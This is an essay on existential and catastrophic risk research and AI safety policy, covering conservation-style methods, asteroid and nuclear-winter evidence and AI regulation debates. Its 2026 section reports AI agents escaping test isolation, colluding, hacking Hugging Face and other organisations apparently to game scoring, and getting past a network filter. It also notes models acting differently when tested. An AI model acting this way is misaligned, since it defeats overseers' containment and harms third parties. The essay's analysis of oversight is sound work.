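Some of the specialists who gave those extinction forecasts work in a young field called existential risk studies or global catastrophic risk research. Its researchers want to prevent global disasters, and they come from philosophy, computer science, climate science, public health and elsewhere. Much of Soulé's description of a crisis discipline fits the field, though its researchers don't usually call it that. The goal is practical, the theory is unsettled and some of the decisions have deadlines. The biggest difference is that researchers have no past human extinctions to learn from.

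### How the field began, and how big it is

In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This covers both extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that the term has no single precise definition. Researchers generally use it for serious harm to people all over the world, whether or not it ends in extinction.

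*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) dates the field from Bostrom's paper, although scientists had issued warnings long before. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan publicised the theory that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter". Most of these scientists wrote about one danger at a time, whereas Bostrom considered the dangers together and asked what humanity might lose in the long run.

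Many of the early researchers were transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits. After 2009 the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good, brought in far more money and people. More recently, researchers have worked with disaster specialists and environmental scientists, and have paid more attention to how weaknesses combine to cause a disaster. Beard and Torres describe these as three "waves", but they overlap, and many people have worked in more than one.

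Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012. The Oxford institute closed in April 2024. By the institute's account, the university's philosophy faculty had barred it from hiring and fundraising since 2020, and then declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Conservation biology had spread across hundreds of universities within twenty years of its founding, so it could have survived losing any one of them much more easily.

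In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the field. They found 3,437 documents in a large open database that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They then grouped documents that cite the same sources, which produced ten clusters on subjects such as AI, climate change, pandemics, governance and food security. The number of documents grew from about ten in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and around a quarter each year were about AI.

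These counts are approximate because some authors use "existential risk" for a threat to one industry or one person, and much of the research on AI appears on internet forums that the database doesn't cover. Nuclear war didn't form a cluster of its own, probably because people had studied it for decades before either phrase existed. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60 per cent of the publications, and about three-quarters of all authors were men. The field also has no journal that covers its whole range, whereas conservation biologists started theirs two years after the meeting in Ann Arbor.

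Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022), in *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, ask how the field should define itself as a community, as a science and as a project to bring about change. Their questions, which they leave open, include how to prioritize risks, how to pursue a coherent scientific approach, and what harm the work might do. Soulé faced similar questions in 1985, but he could identify the animals he wanted to save.

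### Methods and people from conservation

William Sutherland, whose group built the Conservation Evidence database, and Bonnie Wintle, who helped develop the IDEA protocol for questioning experts, have both worked on global catastrophes. With Shahar Avin and others, they published a scheme in 2018 for classifying these catastrophes. It classifies each scenario by which critical system would fail, how the harm would spread around the world, and why people might fail to prevent or limit it.

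Grouping catastrophic risks by their effects is more useful than listing hazards because it shows where one precaution would help against several. A huge volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact and a nuclear war have very different causes, but all three could block sunlight and ruin harvests. A government that can feed people without a normal harvest is better prepared for each of them.

Horizon scanning also came partly from conservation. Sutherland has run a scan of emerging conservation issues every year since 2009. Participants propose little-known developments and score them before and after a discussion, much as in the IDEA protocol. Luke Kemp and colleagues, including Sutherland and Wintle, used a similar procedure for bioengineering in 2020, and in 2024 another group produced a list of 15 possible global catastrophes. Conservationists can check an old list. When Sutherland and colleagues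 reviewed their first scan after ten years, they found that microplastic pollution, one of its topics, had become a major concern. A list of possible catastrophes is harder to check, because if a danger hasn't materialised after ten years, it may have been imaginary or people may have been lucky.

Peter Kareiva, whose "new conservation" Soulé had attacked, published a paper with Valerie Carranza in 2018 on whether environmental damage could end civilisation or the human species. They assessed nine "planetary boundaries", limits that Earth scientists have proposed for human pressure on the environment. They judged that climate change, disruption of the freshwater cycle and ocean acidification could pose an existential risk, partly because the damage can reinforce itself and threaten food and water. They thought the other six, including biodiversity loss, were unlikely to do so.

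Conservation biology and catastrophic-risk research can use the same method for questioning experts, but they differ in what they aim to protect. Soulé would have considered the loss of half the world's species a disaster even if every human came through it comfortably. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, that loss matters mainly if it endangers people or whatever intelligent life succeeds them.

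### What counts as humanity's potential?

Soulé listed his normative postulates separately, so a reader could reject them and still accept the biology. But Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a value judgement, because deciding whether an event would curtail humanity's potential requires some idea of what that potential is.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the field's best-known writers have defined existential catastrophe using a narrow set of beliefs, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". According to this approach, a future full of advanced technology could contain enormous numbers of very happy beings, perhaps no longer human, and we have an overwhelming duty to bring it about. Bostrom accordingly classed a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe in 2013. Cremer and Kemp point out that a world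 where people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years, without much new technology, would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, though few people would put it there.

The choice has practical consequences. Someone who thinks our potential lies in transcending biology will see a halt to some technology as a danger, while someone else may see it as an obvious precaution. The choice also affects how much people should sacrifice, and can make almost any other use of money look frivolous. By one of the lower estimates that Cremer and Kemp cite, 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If each counts as much as a person alive today, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth ten billion lives on average, more than the world's present population.

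The philosopher Toby Ord defines the risk more loosely, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and leaves open what that potential is. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then take its time deciding what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't tell whether they are safe until they know which losses would count. Ord's approach still works where the loss is plain, since an asteroid that killed everyone would rule out nearly every future that anyone wants. It helps much less with a choice between rapid technological progress and a slower, more equal society.

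Defenders of the field can point out that nobody needs unusual ethics to oppose human extinction, since it would kill about eight billion people who are alive now. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* adds that extinction would betray earlier generations, who worked in the trust that later ones would benefit. In 2023, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made the argument about people alive now more exact, using the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to road safety. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly 10 million dollars. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance that all 330 million Americans die would prevent 330,000 deaths on average, so it would be worth about 3.3 trillion dollars, even if future generations counted for nothing.

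Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views condemn extinction. They object to combining it in one definition with outcomes that people judge differently. The cost-benefit argument doesn't justify that, though it is a good answer to anyone who thinks that work on extinction depends on wanting to colonize space. Shulman and Thornley themselves think that democratic governments should not use longtermist ethics to justify doing more than the cost-benefit case supports, because their citizens wouldn't accept it.

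Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study the causes of catastrophes and extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different futures. This would work well for much of the field. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an impact, and an epidemiologist can estimate the spread of a virus, without a view on whether future people count as much as present ones. It would work less well for deciding which outcomes to estimate. Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis will always contain some value judgements, and they want researchers to state them, as Soulé did.

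### When the response is the danger

Cremer and Kemp also worry about what people might do in the name of preventing extinction, since a large enough loss can seem to justify almost any measure. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack helped give the US president sole power to launch the country's nuclear weapons, and it is not clear that this has made anyone safer. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after controlling for the disaster's size and severity. This is suggestive, but governments that expect to cope badly may also be the quickest to declare emergencies.

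Cremer and Kemp's main example from within the field is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019. Bostrom imagined a technology that would let almost anyone destroy a city, and argued that only very intensive policing and much stronger global governance could then protect civilisation. In one version, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials watch for signs of trouble. A defender can say that this is a technical norm that recommends nothing unless such a technology exists. Cremer and Kemp reply that Bostrom published it in a policy journal and listed policy implications, including that some scenarios would require the surveillance before anyone invents the technology. That makes the requirement that the technology exist much weaker, since officials would have to act on a guess.

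Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023), who study the politics of security, raise a related concern about the phrase "existential security", which Ord and others use for a world where the risks are very low. When politicians treat something as a security matter, they tend to move it out of ordinary debate and give it to the military, the police and the intelligence services. Those institutions built the nuclear weapons that first made many people worry about extinction. Hobson and Corry therefore ask, much as Whyte did about dams and parks, whom a programme to secure "humanity" would really protect and whether it would mostly extend the reach of those already powerful.

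Cremer and Kemp favour a democratic remedy, with more varied researchers and citizens' assemblies to judge the policies that researchers recommend. They expect ordinary people to be cautious, and cite surveys in which the public showed little support for using nuclear weapons. But in an experiment by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), about 59 per cent of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers in an imagined war. People in an assembly might reach a different view after discussing it for several weekends. Still, the strongest reason to ask citizens is to get their consent, since they will bear the risk. The argument that they will choose safely is weaker.

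### Does science reward the wrong people?

The philosopher Adrian Currie argued in 2019 that ordinary scientific careers are badly suited to research on existential risk. He calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives match the kind of problem it studies. Scientists get jobs and grants by publishing steadily, which they can do most safely by making small improvements to something that already works. This is sensible when researchers know roughly where the answer lies. Pinkel could improve his leukaemia programme one change at a time because it already cured a few children. Researchers on existential risk have no such starting point, so Currie thinks they need to explore more widely and accept more failures.

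Cailin O'Connor, also a philosopher, used a mathematical model to show how science could become cautious even if no scientist chose to be. She treated research groups as a population in which successful groups train students who go on to found their own. Risky research does better in this model than one might expect, because a single great discovery can launch many careers. But great discoveries are hard to repeat, so the students of a group that made a lucky guess are less likely to match its success. Students of a cautious group learn a method that reliably produces results, and over several generations cautious groups can become the majority. The model does not estimate how often this happens.

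Huw Price, who helped to found the Cambridge centre, is more concerned with reputation. He thinks early warnings of a new kind of catastrophe are likely to sound eccentric, and scientists damage their careers by taking eccentric ideas seriously. His example is cold fusion, the claim by two chemists in 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Others could not reproduce it, and the subject became so disreputable that, in Price's view, respectable scientists could not look at it again without risking their own reputations. He calls this a reputation trap. If scientists wrongly dismissed a warning of disaster in the same way, the harm could be very great.

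Cold fusion also shows the weakness of the argument, since most physicists dismissed it for good reasons. Protecting people who hold unpopular views will certainly protect many mistakes. But checking a warning usually takes far fewer resources than acting on it, and Google's cold fusion project is a fair model of how to check one. From 2015 Google paid about 30 competent researchers to re-examine this disreputable claim. In 2019 they published a report that they had found no evidence of cold fusion, and they kept their careers.

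That works only if there is something to check. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, when many geologists doubted that sudden global catastrophes happened. Ten years later, researchers identified a huge crater in Mexico, which persuaded most of the doubters. No number of quiet years can disprove a warning about a machine or a virus that doesn't exist yet, because its author can always say that the danger still lies ahead. The author should therefore name early signs that others can check, as with long-range forecasts.

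In this field, the maverick may also be the person who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Beard and Torres suggest that some people may have kept their criticisms of the field to themselves for fear that donors would spend their money elsewhere. Protecting only those who raise alarms would discourage such criticism further.

### Learning about something that has never happened

Hospitals could test dexamethasone on thousands of patients, but catastrophic-risk researchers can't run a trial of whether a safety policy prevents extinction, because humanity can die out only once and there is no control group. They can test a vaccine or a food store, but not whether it prevents extinction. When a cancer drug is approved because it shrinks tumours, later trials can show whether it lengthens life. Catastrophic-risk researchers have only indirect measures of success, like tumour shrinkage, and can't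 run a later trial to confirm them.

Researchers also disagree about whose survival the field should protect. Bostrom is concerned with intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include beings that have replaced us, while Cremer and Kemp want to study the survival of *Homo sapiens*. Progress is also harder to measure than in conservation, where people can count kakapos each year and see the number rise. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which people in the field considered what they were trying to achieve and how they could tell whether they were making progress. Publications and funding are easy to count, but both could increase while the danger grows.

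Humanity's survival so far provides some evidence about the risk of extinction from natural hazards. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) calculated that if this risk were 1 in 14,000 per year, our species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is probably lower. The calculation assumes that people today are about as vulnerable as people in the Stone Age were. It may also underestimate past risk, because only a species that survived could make it. And it doesn't cover engineered viruses or nuclear weapons, because we have no similarly long record of surviving them.

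Smaller disasters are more informative about those. COVID-19 showed which governments could organise tests and vaccines, and how quickly supplies ran short. Scaling up from smaller disasters is risky, though, because a much larger one may not work the same way. After an earthquake, help arrives from outside the damaged area, but in a global catastrophe there might be no unaffected area to send it. Historical collapses have the same limitation. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, but farms, tools and most institutions survived. History is still useful as a warning about politics, whatever the next disaster is. Jehn and colleagues cite a survey of past famines, wars and epidemics which concluded that societies mostly responded on a small scale, treating symptoms in the interests of their elites.

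Near misses are relevant evidence about catastrophic risk, but they leave its size very uncertain. In 2014, Patricia Lewis and colleagues listed 13 occasions since 1962 when somebody nearly used nuclear weapons. None led to nuclear war. If each incident had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of getting through all 13 was 88 per cent. If each had a 20 per cent chance, it was still about 5 per cent. So the record suggests that the risk per incident was below 20 per cent, but we can't tell from it whether the risk was 10 per cent or almost nothing. People also read the same incident in opposite ways, since a false alarm that an officer catches is evidence both that alarms go wrong and that officers catch them.

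Studying one component at a time avoids some of this difficulty. Since about 2015, a group of researchers has investigated how to feed people if sunlight dims or electricity fails worldwide, for example by producing protein from microbes or extracting food from leaves. They can measure the cost and nutritional value of these foods now, but not whether governments would distribute them fairly in a panic, so a plan that relies on fair distribution may still fail.

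### Asteroids and nuclear winter

Asteroid defence has the best theory and measurements of any part of catastrophic-risk research. By about 2011, astronomers had found more than 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and none of the known ones is likely to hit Earth in the next century. As of 2025, they had found fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a region.

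When astronomers discover a new asteroid, they calculate its path from a few observations, so they know only a range of places where it might be on a future date. Suppose that range is a line 400,000 kilometres long, and the Earth, which is about 12,800 kilometres wide, lies on it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is about 3 per cent. More observations might halve the range. The chance then rises to about 6 per cent if the Earth is still inside the range, and falls to almost nothing if it isn't.

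The asteroid 2024 YR4 is about 60 metres wide. NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1 per cent on 18 February 2025 and fell to nearly zero within a week. The higher figure was the right estimate from the observations available at the time. Because the possible impact was almost eight years away, waiting a few days for better observations did practically no harm.

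Engineers have also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid roughly 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened its orbit of nearly 12 hours by about 33 minutes, well above the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. Debris flying off the surface made the push between two and five times as strong as the spacecraft alone would have given. Another asteroid might react differently, but changing an asteroid's speed by about a centimetre per second can be enough to prevent an impact if it is done ten years ahead. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994, however, that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

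Nuclear winter is much harder to assess. To estimate the deaths, researchers need to know how likely a war is, how many cities would burn, how much soot the fires would produce, how high it would rise, how far crops would fail, and whether countries would go on trading food. They have been able to check parts of this reasoning against real events. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree, much as climate modellers had predicted. In the same year, burning oil wells in Kuwait produced enormous amounts of smoke. Sagan had warned that it might damage harvests across southern Asia, but most of it stayed too low to have more than local effects. But in 2017, smoke from Canadian forest fires absorbed sunlight, warmed up and rose high into the stratosphere, as the theory of nuclear winter predicts soot would.

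Researchers disagree about how much the soot from burning cities would cool the climate after a nuclear war. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the soot would rise high enough to cool the climate for long. Alan Robock and colleagues, who had predicted severe cooling, objected that the simulated district resembled a suburb of Atlanta and held much less fuel than a dense Asian city. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), including Robock, estimated that a large war between the two countries could cause more than two billion people to starve. If Reisner's group is right about the soot, far fewer people would starve, although the bombs would still kill millions directly.

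Better fire experiments could narrow that disagreement, but they wouldn't show how likely a nuclear war is, and the war won't come with eight years' warning, as an asteroid might. Nuclear winter therefore fits Soulé's description of a crisis subject better than asteroid defence, which has become closer to ordinary engineering with an occasional deadline. A government can still prepare for both nuclear winter and an asteroid impact by storing food and learning how to produce more of it without much sunlight. Its officials can check that the stores are full and the grain is edible, but not whether the stores would last, because that depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere.

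## How are decisions about AI risk made before the evidence is in?

Researchers can spend decades refining their estimates of the risks from asteroids and nuclear weapons because these change slowly. An AI system can be out of date within a year, so a study of its dangers may appear after most people have stopped using it. Researchers also disagree about which dangers AI safety covers, and the definition affects whom a government consults and what it counts as evidence.

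The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. This covers tests of whether a chatbot will explain how to make a chemical weapon, and theories about whether a very capable system would resist human control. It also covers work on biased algorithms, leaked personal data and misinformation, which people in AI safety have often treated as outside their field. It leaves out research with other aims, such as studying whether a company's power over an AI system is legitimate, or how AI could give people new ways to take part in politics.

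Like Ehrenfeld's definition of conservation biology, this definition of AI safety includes people based on their goal, whatever their training. Harding and Kirk-Giannini contrast it with two narrower ideas. One limits AI safety to catastrophes from future systems. The other treats it as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude most philosophers and people who draft laws. The two argue that small and large harms often have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because it learned from text containing both. They also worry that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules for the products they sell now.

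Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety. They searched two large databases in November 2023, followed up citations, and selected the papers from about 2,800 candidates. They then sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, the corrupted or unusual data that cause AI systems to make mistakes. The smallest concerned undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers on extinction. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that about two-thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested a practical way to reduce a risk.

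These proportions depend heavily on how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. One of their search terms was "robust", a common word in research on noisy data, though they kept only papers that gave safety as a motive. They also acknowledge missing most preprints, much company research and the internet forums where people discuss catastrophic risk. Their review shows that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it can't show how the whole field divides its effort.

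The main argument for a narrower focus is that people can often correct a biased algorithm after it has done harm, but may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. A broad definition could also let a company call routine product testing safety research and neglect the worst outcomes. *What Is AI Safety?* replies that work on catastrophes can still come first under the broad definition if it would prevent the most harm, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it wouldn't. This assumes people can compare the value of the two kinds of work, which is difficult when they disagree so much about the chance of a catastrophe. It seems better to include both kinds of work in the field and reserve some money and staff for each, as a hospital keeps a burns unit even though more of its patients have flu.

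### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on risks from the most capable AI systems because scientists understand these risks least and governments find it hardest to know when to act on them. The previous edition also covered bias, privacy and copyright. Governments commissioned the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

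Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but collecting and assessing evidence about their effects takes time. Governments that act too early may adopt measures that don't work or that do harm, and then find them hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. Soulé's park planners had a similar problem, but the forests of Irian Jaya would have changed less during the wait for a survey than AI systems do while evidence is collected.

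Evidence is much better for some AI risks than for others. Criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, so investigators can study real cases. For "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, researchers rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed were not capable enough to pose this risk, but were improving in relevant areas.

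Direct tests can also overstate or understate risk. A model may score well on biology questions but be of little help in a laboratory. It may also behave well in a test and badly after release, since models now more often distinguish testing from real use.

Besides imposing strict rules or waiting for evidence, governments can require developers to record and disclose what they know. This usually costs less than a ban and improves later decisions. People on opposite sides of the AI policy debate agree on this more often than one might expect.

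### Who should produce the evidence?

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

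Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding evidence before regulating AI can stop that evidence from appearing. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. Casper and colleagues compare calls to wait with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which emphasised uncertainty to delay regulation.

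The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. By 1965 doctors had many studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and the industry disputed them. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, so people who ask for more evidence may sincerely want it. Casper and colleagues themselves caution against assuming that everyone who calls for evidence-based policy has the same motives.

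Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Lack of knowledge about an ingredient can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, such as registering powerful models with the government, paying for independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, while Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

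Casper and colleagues had complained that the milestones in Bommasani's 2024 article, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague. In 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors made more specific proposals in *Science*. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and legally protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom requested after his veto and Bommasani helped to write, adds that evidence can come from simulations, scientific reasoning and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as from harm that has already happened.

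The two groups therefore want many of the same process rules, but they disagree about bans, compulsory pauses and other strict measures. Bommasani's high standard is better suited to expensive measures that are hard to reverse than to cheap, temporary ones.

Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the drawbacks of process rules. They consider the burden of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks. But a report that nobody checks can reassure officials without making anyone safer, like a bat bridge that bats don't use. Their proposal that courts compare one developer's documents with another's would help, but only after somebody had sued.

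### A precaution in biology

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's safety policy required extra safeguards for any model with "High" capability in biology, enough to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but would treat it as though it had. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations automatically and could suspend users' accounts.

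A trial was already under way to test whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with safety training but no instruction in the work itself. Their five tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

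The main outcome was completing three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The ratio of these success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

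The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the low rate they found, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance if it tripled them.

Suppose that, before the trial, someone thought it equally likely that AI tripled the odds and that it made no difference. The trial had roughly a 95 per cent chance of finding no significant benefit if AI made no difference, and a 27 per cent chance if AI tripled the odds. Since the trial found no significant benefit, that person's probability of a tripling should fall from 50 per cent to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.95), or about 22 per cent. The same calculation for a doubling gives a fall to only about 40 per cent. The AI group did slightly worse, so using the exact results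 would give somewhat lower probabilities, but it wouldn't rule out a doubling.

Some results suggested that AI helped. About 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. In an analysis they chose after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences.

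OpenAI had to decide in July 2025, seven months before these results appeared. A biological weapon could do so much harm that even a modest chance of the model helping someone make one could justify the safeguards. Their main drawbacks were extra monitoring and some refusals of legitimate questions, and OpenAI could relax the safeguards later. Even if the results had clearly shown no danger, that alone would not have made the precaution a mistake.

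The trial also tested something different from the product OpenAI released. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among their models, and the developers had switched off the automatic safety filters on the models in the trial. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a novice would otherwise have to obtain, so the trial could overstate the danger. But a determined group might have more skill and time than the trial's participants, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

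The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots could not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about how much the next generation of models will help someone who has practised using them. Later models need their own tests. Developers had already released more capable models by the time the paper appeared, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models by early October 2026.

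### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as dangerous without proof of harm, but its training pauses in 2026 followed actual incidents. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were the likely source. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test would be scored.

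OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. According to its September post *Path to Astra* and an August report by Axios, the company stopped this training for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also stopped any internal work on its new model, Astra, that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy.

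On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent OpenAI was training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Both the company and the press said the concern was that agents were exceeding their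 limits. People could conclude that OpenAI should fix this problem first without settling whether AI could cause human extinction.

The pause was also fairly easy to reverse, although the company lost time against its competitors. Deciding when to restart is harder. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That aim is reasonable, but outsiders can't check a company's confidence. Specifying the required results in advance, as the orange-bellied parrot's recovery plan does, would be more useful.

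A test of the safeguards would give outsiders something to check, but it would need many runs. Suppose agents try to escape from a repaired system 300 times and never succeed. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no escapes, so the test can't confidently rule out a rate slightly below 1 per cent. At a 1 per cent rate, about 12 of 1,200 agents would escape if each tried once. The calculation assumes that agents behave in the test as they would elsewhere.

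Outside evaluators could at least examine the tests. In September Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Evaluators will be most useful if a company has to show them its evidence before it restarts, and if they can publish their disagreements.

### Testing something that keeps changing

Other hospitals that repeated Pinkel's leukaemia studies tested the same drugs he had used. AI developers, however, may replace a model several times between the start of a trial and its publication, and an old model may become more capable when someone connects it to new tools. A null result from a single trial therefore goes out of date much sooner than it would in medicine. If researchers repeat the same test on each new model, the results can still show how quickly performance is changing.

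AI developers also produce much of the evidence about their own products. Drug companies do too, but the FDA can demand the data and refuse to approve a drug without them. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers have incentives to keep important information private and that most of their safety practices are voluntary. Even the Boston trial received money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that had a representative on the trial's advisory board. There are good reasons to trust the result despite the industry funding, because Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance and hid from the assessors which group each sample came from.

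In some ways AI is easier to study than a rare animal. Researchers can run thousands of copies of a model, give them the same task and change one condition at a time. They can test whether a model writes working malicious code or escapes from a simulated network. But an AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently because it is being tested. Researchers also can't directly test how a whole society would respond to systems that no one has built yet.

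### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that estimates of extinction risk should guide policy. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) offers a broader alternative and argues that AI is "normal" in the sense that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products widely adopted. Adoption requires organisations to change how they work, and hospitals and other high-risk users move slowly because mistakes can do serious harm. They think slow adoption gives people time to notice and correct problems.

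Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies. They argue that this would give those companies a great deal of power and leave society with few other defences if a restricted model leaked or a rival built its own. They prefer to strengthen defences where attacks happen, for example by improving computer security. They also want governments to gather better evidence, including through incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Both take the risks seriously enough to have contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*.

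Kasirzadeh makes a related case for treating AI safety as part of ordinary safety engineering. Aircraft inspection became strict through decades of learning from failures, and she thinks AI standards could develop similarly, with a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation. Learning from failures is a good way to deal with most of them, but it is less reassuring when a failure could be so large that nobody could learn from it.

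The Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. A sceptic can reasonably call it a security failure that OpenAI contained and can prevent in future with better isolation and monitoring. But slow adoption gives little protection here, because the agents attacked another company while OpenAI was still testing them. Even if hospitals take ten years to adopt a technology, that delay doesn't slow down what happens on the developer's own computers.

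### Planning for emergencies without predicting them

Governments can prepare for AI emergencies even if they never agree on how likely each one is. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose that planning start with what a government would need to be able to do. Suppose an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers. Without estimating how likely this is, officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone had the legal power to make the owner of the computers switch them off.

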